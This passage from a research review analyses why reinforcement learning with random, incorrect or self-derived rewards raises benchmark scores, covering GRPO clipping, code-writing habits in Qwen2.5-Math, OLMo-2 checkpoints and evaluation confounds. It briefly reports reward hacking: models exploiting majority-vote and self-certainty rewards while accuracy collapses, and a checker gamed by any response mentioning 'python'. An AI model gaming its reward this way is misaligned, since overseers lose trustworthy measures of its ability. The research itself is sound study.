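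*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated part of this experiment with the same setup. As before, random and incorrect rewards noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score, but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved only slightly. Shao and colleagues likewise found that models already trained with reinforcement learning barely improved, even with correct rewards.

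They also repeated Wang's training on the wind problem with ten models and found that it seldom helped outside the Qwen family. Their version left out the entropy term, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH500, compared with 71.2% for the checkpoint Wang's team released. A single setting may therefore change the result by more than 15 points, even within one family.

### Python that never runs

To explain why Qwen2.5-Math responds so strongly, Shao and colleagues looked at how it writes its answers. Before any training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 answers contained Python code, which the model had no way to run. The researchers call this code reasoning. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program, wrote the output the program would have printed, 10.816653826391969, and then gave the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

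Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28.0%. (One table in the paper has 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) With four of the five rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly, eventually reaching 95.6%, and accuracy rose with it. With correct rewards the share later fell to 47% by step 150, as the model became better at solving problems in words.

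The team also compared each answer before and after training. On average across the rewards, problems where the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 78.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, used code in 92.2% of its answers but was more accurate without it, and 93.9% of its gain came from problems where it stopped using code.

More frequent code can't explain the whole gain from random rewards. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share from 65.0% to 95.6% would have brought the score to

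$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5$$

This is a gain of about 10 points, roughly half of the 21.4 observed, so the model must also have become more accurate within at least one of the two styles.

### Inducing and suppressing the habit

To test whether writing code causes the improvement in accuracy or only correlates with it, the team directly changed how often the models wrote code. First, without any training, they made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

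| Model | Answers with code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) | MATH500 score, normal (%) | MATH500 score, forced opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | – | 3.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
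| OLMo2-7B | 0 | – | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | – | 36.8 | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0 | – | 36.8 | 36.8 | 8.2 |

Forcing answers to open with one particular sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's by 24.2, but lowered both Llama models' scores by more than 20. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 19.4 points although it already used code in most answers, so the forced opening must have affected more than how often the model used code.

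Next, the team trained models with a reward for any response containing the word "python", correct or not. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening, while other models improved little. However, *Checking the Checkers* reports that in arithmetic tasks that Egashira and colleagues (2026) built, a model trained with a checker that also accepted any response containing "python" ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker.

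Finally, Shao and colleagues suppressed the habit by withholding the reward from any response that contained "python". The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed by reward:

- The format reward no longer improved the model at all.
- The incorrect reward still worked as well as before on MATH500, but less well on harder tests.
- Correct rewards still produced gains.

OLMo2-7B-SFT is less accurate when it uses code. The format and incorrect rewards had lowered its score, but with the ban on code they raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively.

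Writing code is therefore an important cause of the gain from the format reward, but spurious rewards can bring out other habits too. Qwen2.5-Math models also tend to repeat themselves, and rewarding any response in which no string was repeated more than ten times improved both of them. The same reward did little for other models or made them worse. In each case, training reinforced something the model could already do, and the score rose only if that habit was associated with correct answers.

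### Agreement and confidence as rewards

Majority-vote rewards need no answer key, because the model's own most common answer serves as the label. Shao and colleagues fixed these labels before training. In *TTRL*, Zuo and colleagues (2025) updated them during training and trained on the test questions, without their answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

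At the start of training only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. A wrong label still gives the right verdict on a response that is wrong in some other way. If every problem has the same number of responses, and $x$ is the share of correct rewards on problems with a wrong label, then

$$0.37 + 0.63x = 0.92, \qquad x \approx 0.87$$

On those problems, about 87% of responses gave neither the label nor the correct answer, so they correctly received no reward. This protection weakens as the model's answers become more uniform, because more of them then match the wrong label.

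Longer runs on larger training sets show this failure. In another study that the review covers, He and colleagues (2026) found that every reward they derived from the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. In another group's run, the accuracy of the sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, and the reward again rose.

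An average score can fail to show the damage. Lin and colleagues (2026) studied three models trained on majority votes. Together, the models lost 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, yet their pass@1 scores did not fall. Outside checks can prevent some of these failures. In one study, correct labels for a well-chosen 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but labels for a random 20% did not.

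Other methods reward confidence instead of agreement. Entropy minimization trains the model to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens, and needs no labels. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes earlier work where this substantially improved reasoning, supposedly because greater confidence brings out ability the model already has. But Wang's entropy-only runs pushed the model towards more varied output and also raised scores, at least for the first few steps, so greater confidence can't be the only way to get such a gain.

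Self-certainty, a related reward, scores each response by how confident the model is in it. When a frozen copy of the model did the scoring, the model being trained learned to exploit the reward near step 100. Training remained stable for 150 steps when the current model did the scoring, but longer runs in other studies collapsed, so a short run can make this kind of reward look safer than it is.

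### Algorithms that do not respond to random rewards

In a 2025 note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms. If rewards are random, every version of the model gets the same average reward, so the true policy gradient is zero. An algorithm that follows this gradient should leave the average score unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms, using either random or correct rewards.

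Two of the algorithms, RLoo and REBEL, are designed to follow the policy gradient or a close variant of it. Their scores stayed flat with random rewards and rose with correct ones. The other two, PPO and GRPO, changed the score considerably with random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

RLoo and GRPO are similar in most respects. RLoo compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group:

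$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,\big(r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)$$

This is GRPO's numerator multiplied by a constant. The main remaining differences are that GRPO divides by the standard deviation and clips its updates, so the unusual behaviour probably comes from one or both of these.

The team also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, did not show this tendency.

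The flat results make it unlikely that every kind of training on random rewards improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO results are harder to reconcile with those of Shao and colleagues, who ran several seeds and found consistent gains. The two teams used the same model but different training problems, and possibly other different settings. Two seeds with opposite results are also too few to show what GRPO does on average.

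### Which models respond

Large gains from random rewards are best established for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where two teams found them with the same setup. The evidence for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is weaker. Shao and colleagues found no clear benefit, and *Checking the Checkers* reports no learning when half of the questions had flipped rewards, which also makes $J$ zero. With 40% flipped, the model reached 72.02% on MATH500, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped.

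Models outside the Qwen family can also improve with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems for 500 steps each. An early checkpoint, after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, gained about half a point on average with either correct or random rewards. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random rewards.

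Developers often follow pretraining with mid-training, a shorter stage on selected, more task-focused data. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised the score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs. Four runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four averaged close to the starting score, so a single run could have shown a large gain or almost none.

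The response did not last through mid-training. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in the finished OLMo2-7B, though they also used a different test.

How a model responds to rewards also depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards brought the same model to 97.5% on a test of looking up invented facts, but to only 8.5% on arithmetic. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise attributes conflicting results in this field to differences in how well models already fit their tasks.

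Few newer models have been tested. OLMo-3-7B, released in 2025, also gained a lot from random rewards, but the gains appeared later in mid-training than they did for OLMo-2. SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model, gained substantially from correct rewards and little from random ones at every checkpoint tested. Of the 46 training studies that *Checking the Checkers* covers, 44 include a Qwen model, and few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters. Little is therefore known about how larger or more recent models respond.

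In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues write that the gains from random rewards do not reflect "genuine capability improvements". The conference version recommends that researchers test new methods on several model families and include a run with spurious rewards as a control. If a new method beats the untrained model but not the control, the gain is not evidence that the model learned anything from the new method's reward.

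## Explanations of the gain from random rewards

Random rewards don't depend on whether an answer is correct, so it is not obvious why training on them should move a model's score in any particular direction. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the gain. Shao and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's clipping rule. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject this explanation and argue that stronger models benefit more. Mao, Yu and colleagues, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point to the state of the starting model and the contents of the training prompts.

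*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately proposes that training activates memorised answers. That would explain where the gain comes from, but not why a random reward activates those answers.

### A push with no average direction

Shao and colleagues point out that the gain from random rewards can't be explained by most of the rewarded responses being correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too.

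The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and a coin gives every response the same chance of a positive one. Each response therefore has an expected advantage of zero. Without clipping, the update from one group is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,s_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{g}] = 0$$

where $s_i$ is the direction in weight space that makes response $i$ more probable. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change this result. So if the rewards in Oertell's two-option test did not depend on the option chosen, that division is unlikely to have caused GRPO's drift towards the likelier option.

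Individual updates are still far from zero. Mao and colleagues calculated their spread for a fair coin:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{g}) = \frac{1 - 2^{1-G}}{G}\,F$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average of $s_i s_i^{\top}$, which measures how sensitive the response probabilities are to movement in each direction in weight space. Each update moves the weights randomly, and $F$ determines which directions get the largest movements. $F$ depends on both the model and the prompt, so changing either changes which behaviours training disturbs.

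Random changes to the log-odds of a behaviour, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, can also change how often it occurs on average, because probability does not change linearly with log-odds. Suppose a model writes code in 65% of its answers, and training raises or lowers the log-odds of doing so by 0.5 with equal chance. The share becomes either 75.4% or 53.0%, so separate runs diverge, and the average across runs falls slightly to 64.2%.

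The same arithmetic produces an average gain when the starting score is low. If a score of 13.5% moves up or down by 2 in log-odds, it becomes 53.6% or 2.1%, an average of 27.8%. The average rises by 14 points, even though nothing in the training pushes the model toward correct answers, because there is more room above the starting score than below it. This is only a toy model, since a test score is not a single probability, but it suggests that average gains in weak models need not have a special cause. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% in Shao's experiments. The effect almost vanishes at that score, so a consistent gain there needs something that pushes the updates in one direction.

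### How clipping could supply a direction

Once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its value at sampling, clipping removes any push to raise it further but leaves any push to lower it. With random rewards, the two pushes would otherwise cancel on average, so removing one leaves a net push downwards. Below 0.8 times the value at sampling, clipping instead removes any push to lower the probability further, which leaves a net push upwards.

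Shao and colleagues define the clipping bias as the difference that clipping makes to the average gradient. In the notation used earlier, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling, the contribution of one token is

$$
\text{bias} = \mu \times
\begin{cases}
+\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\
0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\
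-\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon
\end{cases}
$$

The constant $\mu$ is the probability of a positive advantage times the average size of a positive advantage. For a fair coin and groups of 16, it is about 0.48.

This bias pulls probabilities back towards the permitted range. It favours likely tokens only because no probability can exceed 1. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$, which it cannot reach, so clipping never pulls it down but does pull it up if it falls below 0.68. Clipping pulls a token at 0.02 down if it rises above 0.024 and up if it falls below 0.016. The upper limit has no effect on any token above $1/1.2 \approx 0.833$. Likely tokens can therefore keep the probability they gain by chance, while unlikely tokens tend to lose it.

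According to this explanation, random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. This helps Qwen2.5-Math, which tends to write code and is more often correct when it does, but not models without such a tendency.

The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A token with probability 0.85 gets the upward pull only if it loses a fifth of its probability within one training step, a fall of 0.98 in log-odds. The token with probability 0.02 reaches its cap after a rise of only 0.19 in log-odds. Most of the bias would therefore have to come from holding rare tokens down rather than lifting common ones.

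### Removing the clipping

The Shao team tested the explanation by removing clipping from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training in three ways. They switched it off in the code, enlarged each update to cover all 1,024 responses in a step, or sampled fewer responses so that one update used them all. The second and third methods work because they leave only one update per step, and clipping can't act on the first update.

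With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose, the model wrote more code, and its MATH500 score rose by about 21 points. In the main comparison, none of the runs without clipping showed this pattern within 650 steps. When the team repeated the comparison with several random seeds, the average score improved with clipping but did not improve meaningfully without it.

Two details weaken this evidence. The runs with one update per step made an eighth as many updates as the standard runs, so the model had less opportunity to change in any direction. Switching clipping off in the code kept the number of updates the same, but performance became erratic and some runs ended with high scores. A single run can therefore improve a great deal without clipping, so the case for clipping as the explanation depends on averages over seeds.

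The June 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision attributes the gain to the clipping bias.

### How often clipping acts

Chen and colleagues used the same model, training problems and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs often improved without clipping, and some got worse with it. They found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the average was about 0.1%.

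To judge whether so little clipping could matter, they split the training objective into a raw term and a correction from clipping. They proved that, for their settings, the raw term is on average at least about 17 times as large as the correction. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

But the bound compares sizes, not directions. With random rewards the raw term is as likely to push one way as the other, so its total after $n$ updates grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. A small correction that always pointed the same way would grow as $n$. If the ratio were exactly 17, the correction would catch up after

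$$17^2 = 289 \text{ updates}$$

or about 36 steps with eight updates each. A 300-step run has 2,400 updates, enough for a steady correction to overcome a ratio of up to 49. The true ratio may be higher than the bound, and the correction need not be steady, so this calculation doesn't rescue the clipping explanation. It does mean that the bound can't rule it out.

The runs without clipping are better evidence, though they conflict with Shao's averages. The conflict may be partly because Chen's team used the default prompt of their training software, while Shao's team used the one supplied with Qwen2.5-Math. In Shao's tests, the untrained model's MATH500 score ranged from 49.4% to 68.8% depending on the prompt, and a higher starting score leaves less room for improvement.

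Results from OLMo-2 are also evidence that the gains don't require clipping. Mao and colleagues made one update per group of responses, so there was almost nothing to clip. In an early set of 55 runs, 30 of which used random rewards throughout, no token left the permitted range in any of the 27,500 steps, and the team reports that gains still occurred. Clipping may still explain why the gains are consistent in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

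### Entropy can rise or fall

Chen's team did find that clipping clearly affects policy entropy. With random rewards, entropy fell steadily in the runs with clipping and rose in the runs without it. Scores could improve in both cases, so greater confidence (lower entropy) does not by itself explain the higher scores.

A widely used approximation from Cui and colleagues predicts that random rewards should not change entropy. It ties the change in entropy to the covariance between a response's log-probability and its advantage, which is zero when rewards are random. Chen and colleagues showed that smaller, second-order terms then determine the change. For a choice between two options, unclipped updates on random rewards lower the expected entropy if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824, and raise it if the probability is above that. Clipping also pushes entropy down.

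Whether lower entropy helps depends on what the model becomes more confident about. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on past AIME problems, which are much harder for it, its score fluctuated over 20 passes without improving much. Two stronger models improved early in the same kind of training: QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions.

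### Stronger starting models

From these results, Chen's team proposed that random rewards favour models that already answer most of the training problems correctly. Their most striking case is the distilled Llama model, which rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps when trained without clipping. At around step 150, its gradients exploded and its score fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping, which kept training stable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make a similar gain, although Shao's team had seen it improve after 100 steps.

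The distilled Llama result shows that models other than Qwen can gain on MATH500 from random rewards. It is weaker evidence against contamination as the explanation, because the paper reporting it notes that both the base model and the teacher of this Llama model show signs of contamination on that test. The comparison also changes the model's family, size and earlier training at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the model's strength.

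To explain the pattern, the authors measure how much of the push towards correct answers disappears when a coin replaces the checker. Let $n_c$ of $G$ responses be correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a perfect checker gives the correct responses a total advantage of

$$n_c\left(1 - \frac{n_c}{G}\right) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

The authors call the shortfall from this total the damage. With a fair coin, they find that its expected value is also $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, and that its variance is a quarter of that. For groups of 16, the formulas give:

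| Correct responses | Push with correct rewards | Average damage from a coin | Average push left | Standard deviation of the push left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |

Random rewards give zero expected push towards correct answers, so the expected damage equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given. This damage is the same for 4 correct responses as for 12. Above half correct, a stronger model suffers less damage only because correct rewards would have given it a smaller push.

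A further theorem shows that when most responses are correct, more of the damage comes from correct responses that miss a reward than from wrong responses that receive one. The average push towards correct answers is still zero.

The formula predicts smaller fluctuations as accuracy rises above half, and training curves in the experiments were smoother for models starting near 70% than for models starting near 50%. But the predicted drop is small, from a standard deviation of 1.00 with 8 correct responses to 0.93 with 11. The formula therefore does not explain why strong models would gain more from random rewards, though they may well do so.

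### Identical responses, different models

If the share of correct responses determined the outcome, two models trained on the same responses with the same rewards should change in similar ways. Mao and colleagues tested this on two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They had each checkpoint answer newly generated arithmetic problems, assigned rewards by coin toss, and trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers.

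The responses stayed fixed throughout. In each of 16 paired runs of 500 updates, the two checkpoints also started with the same LoRA weights, a small set of added weights that the team trained while keeping the original model frozen. The last column below shows each average without its best run, calculated from the published means.

| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting score (%) | Best final score (%) | Mean gain (points) | Mean gain without the best run (points) |
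|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 | 11.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets, but with responses from the end of pretraining, nearly all of its average gain came from one run that reached 80.0%. The other fifteen runs gained about 0.4 points on average, hardly more than the earlier checkpoint did. The difference is much more reliable with the mid-training responses, where it remains even without the best run.

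The source of the responses also mattered. On average, the later checkpoint gained three times as much from its own responses as from the earlier checkpoint's. The authors accept that Chen's explanation could account for such differences. They note that Chen's analysis concerns models learning from their own fresh responses, so this experiment does not refute it directly.

The later checkpoint may have gained more partly because it started with a higher score, rather than because it had more unused ability. In the toy model above, the random push that raises an average of 13.5% by 14 points raises an average of 2.5% by only about 6. Comparing two checkpoints with equal starting scores would have avoided this problem.

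### Prompts without problems

Mao's team also took a later mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5% on the arithmetic test, and replaced every training question with random tokens. In one version, the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the whole prompt was random tokens. The team did 32 runs of each version with random rewards, and still tested the model on real questions.

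The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while every recorded score without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The weights moved about as far in both versions, so a lack of training does not explain the low scores without the instruction. The team saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A prompt with no real question has no correct answer to reinforce, even by luck. The gain probably occurs because the instruction makes the model produce the general form of a worked solution, and random updates then change how it does so. However, the fully random prompts omitted digits and task words such as "solve" and "answer" as well as the instruction, so the result does not show which cue mattered.

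Real prompts on other subjects may have a similar effect. Mao's team cites work by Clay and colleagues (2026) in which random-reward training on mathematics prompts improved Qwen2.5-Math, but training on general chat prompts improved its MATH score only slightly and lowered its score on another competition test.

### Reachability

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far, and how easily, a model can improve under given limits on its training. For a checkpoint $\theta_0$ and a training budget $B$, they define it as

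$$\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

where $J$ is the test score and $\mathcal{A}$ ranges over the permitted training procedures. In words, it is the highest average score that any permitted procedure can achieve within the budget. If no permitted procedure may use the answer key, training on random rewards is one of the options. Its average result is then a lower bound on reachability.

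A model's current score can be a poor guide to this quantity. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic test, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

The team describes three stages in OLMo-2's development. A "dormant" checkpoint barely improves with any reward, a "receptive" one improves only with correct rewards, and an "autodidactic" one can improve even with random rewards. On arithmetic, the stages appeared in that order during pretraining and mid-training. On programming problems, gains from correct and random rewards first appeared together, in mid-training.

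Supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic gave a similar order. Training on full worked solutions became effective earlier in the model's development, while training with the numbers masked out worked best later. This suggests the pattern is not specific to GRPO.

Reachability describes how a model responds to training but does not explain the cause. The paper suggests that the prompt draws out useful behaviour and that some random updates happen to strengthen it. It leaves open whether the model combines its skills in a new way or learns a more reliable style of answering.

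### Average gains and best runs

Much of this evidence depends on which runs the researchers report. Reachability is defined by an average, but the scores of 8.5%, 55%, 68.5% and 80.0% above all come from the best run in a set. The best run shows that training can produce such a model at least once, but not what a developer should expect from a single run.

Picking the best run also brings back the information that random rewards were meant to exclude. Mao and colleagues prove that random-reward training is independent of the answer key, in the sense that swapping the checker for a different one would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged. But someone who scores the finished runs and keeps the best one is using the answer key. Choosing one of $N$ runs can add up to

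$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

of information about the correct answers, which is 3 bits for 8 runs and 5 bits for 32. That sounds negligible, but a single bit is enough to choose between a failed run and an excellent one. The team had also chosen its training settings after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs scored against correct answers, and the bound does not count that information.

Best scores from different numbers of runs are not comparable either. If one run in 16 makes a large jump, the chance of seeing at least one jump is 40% with 8 runs and 87% with 32. A few failed runs also don't prove that success is rare. The team calculated that no successes in eight runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 37%.

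Only a few of the mid-training checkpoints had large average gains from random rewards, so the autodidactic stage looks more like a sensitivity that comes and goes between neighbouring checkpoints than a lasting stage of development.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different average gains. If clipping is the cause, the average gain should disappear without it. If the model's strength is the cause, models with the same share of correct responses should gain about equally, with or without clipping. If the starting state matters beyond current performance, two models with equal scores should still gain different amounts. No team has tested all three explanations on the same models. Most of the evidence about clipping comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while most of the evidence about the starting state comes from OLMo-2 runs in which clipping rarely took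 effect.

A suitable experiment would start with two checkpoints that have the same score but gain very different amounts from correct rewards. Researchers would train each checkpoint on random rewards, with and without clipping, using the same prompts and number of updates. Each step would need several updates so that clipping could take effect.

The random-reward runs should also leave out a small extra term that Mao's team used only in those runs. The term slightly lowers the probability of sampled tokens. Because the team's sampling excluded the least likely tokens, the term's average effect may not be zero, so it could push the training in a direction unrelated to the rewards.

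The experiment would need many runs. If the results split as widely as they did at the first mid-training checkpoint, the average of eight runs would have a standard error of about 10 points, and the average of 32 runs about 5. Both checkpoints should also start near 50%, so that random changes have as much room to lower the score as to raise it.

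## What the benchmark gains consist of

A benchmark score can rise for several reasons at once. The model may learn to finish its answers in a form the grader accepts. An unsuitable prompt may have made the starting score too low. The model may recall test problems from pretraining, or it may more often find solutions that it used to find only occasionally. Researchers have estimated the size of most of these effects, mainly for Qwen2.5-Math models. The estimates overlap, so they do not add up to the total gain.

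### Format correction

To see how much of their gain came from format, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a reward for any response from which the checker could extract a final answer, right or wrong. On the full pool of 1,209 problems, this reward raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 65.0%. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 73.6%, as did training on problem 13 alone. The 8.6-point difference matches the improvement beyond format correction that they report in their conference abstract.

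By this measure, format accounts for 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH500, or 77%. Across the six tests it accounts for 11.1 of 18.1 points, or 61%.

When the model trained on the wind problem alone, the correctness reward beat the format reward by 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 on average. This comparison isolates the effect of correctness better than the one on the full pool, because both rewards led the model to box its final answer about equally often. On the full pool, the share of boxed answers reached 100% with the correctness reward but only 94% with the format reward, so part of the 8.6-point gap there may still come from formatting. Training problems 7, 11 and 606 brought the model only to about 64%, no higher than the format reward did.

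"Format correction" suggests that the model already had the right answer and wrote it in the wrong place. Wang's team tested this by using another model, QwQ-32B, to check whether each response in the wind-problem run contained the right answer anywhere, boxed or not.

| Step | 0 | 20 | 60 | 500 | 1,300 | 1,860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a boxed answer (%) | 59.6 | 83.6 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 94.2 |
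| Right answer anywhere, judged by QwQ-32B (%) | 35.8 | 57.2 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 74.6 |

Before training, QwQ-32B marked 35.8% of the model's responses correct, and the ordinary grader marked 36.0% correct. The responses without a boxed answer therefore hardly ever contained a right answer. Many never reached an answer, since about 40% of the untrained model's MATH500 responses ended in repetition. Given one cubic equation, the model copied out the question and then printed "Highlight" over and over. In the first 60 steps of training, the model mostly learned to finish its solutions.

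Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that training can turn abstentions into confident answers, which raises scores on any test that does not penalise mistakes. In the wind-problem run, if the grader counts only boxed answers, right answers rose from 36.0% to 69.8% by step 60, while wrong answers rose only from 23.6% to 27.6%. The model could evidently solve many of these problems once it stopped breaking off before reaching an answer.

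After step 60, the share of boxed answers stopped rising, but the score rose another 4.2 points. That part of the gain is harder to attribute to formatting.

### Prompts that do the work of training

If a model fails mainly because it does not finish its answers, a different prompt may help as much as training. Shao and colleagues, the Spurious Rewards team, found an extreme case. They put the test question into a passage of lorem ipsum, the meaningless text designers use as a placeholder. Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH500 than with Qwen's default prompt. Training with random rewards had raised the same model's score by 21.4 points.

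The untrained model's score depends heavily on how researchers ask the question:

| How researchers asked the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Default prompt, Shao's evaluation | 49.4 |
| Default prompt, Wang's evaluation | 51.0 |
| One of Qwen's own worked examples in the prompt | 54.0 |
| Four of Qwen's own worked examples in the prompt | 59.2 |
| Answer forced to open with a sentence about Python | 64.4 |
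| Placeholder text around the question | 68.8 |
| The wind problem in the prompt, with the model's own solution | 75.4 |

Scores vary by 26 points across prompts, nearly as much as the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. The higher scores are somewhat inflated, because choosing a prompt by its test score introduces selection bias, just as choosing a checkpoint that way does. But the content of the prompt matters less than one would expect, since meaningless text worked better than four worked examples.

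*Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that chat templates substantially lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These templates add fixed text that marks what comes from the user and what comes from the model, and base models have not learned to use them. In the paper's runs, reinforcement learning mostly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the level that the untrained model had already reached without a template.

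### Starting scores and chosen checkpoints

A low starting score makes any gain look larger. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested untrained and trained models in one standard setup, with suitable prompts and sampling settings tuned for each model. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 51.7% on MATH500, compared with the 36.0% measured by Wang's team. The untrained 7-billion-parameter version scored 64.3%, compared with the 49.4% measured by Shao's team.

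Chandak and colleagues compared such figures with the claims of seven popular papers, including the one-problem and random-reward studies. In quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a proper evaluation. For Shao's five rewards, the higher starting score changes the picture as follows:

| Reward | Score after training (%) | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
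|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Incorrect | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The comparison in the last column is also unfair, because the trained and untrained models were evaluated in different setups. The standard setup might have raised the trained models' scores too. A fair comparison requires testing both models in the same setup, which Hochlehnert and colleagues did for several models that other teams had trained with correct rewards. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 21.8 points, from 51.7% to 73.5%, after training with a recipe called Oat-Zero. Three 7-billion-parameter models gained between 12.2 and 15.1 points.

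When the rewards are correct, roughly half of the usual headline gain remains after the untrained model's starting score is measured fairly. No figures from the same setup have been published for the models trained on one problem or with random rewards. The random-reward model has the smallest margin over the untrained model, which comes within 2 points of its score with the placeholder prompt alone.

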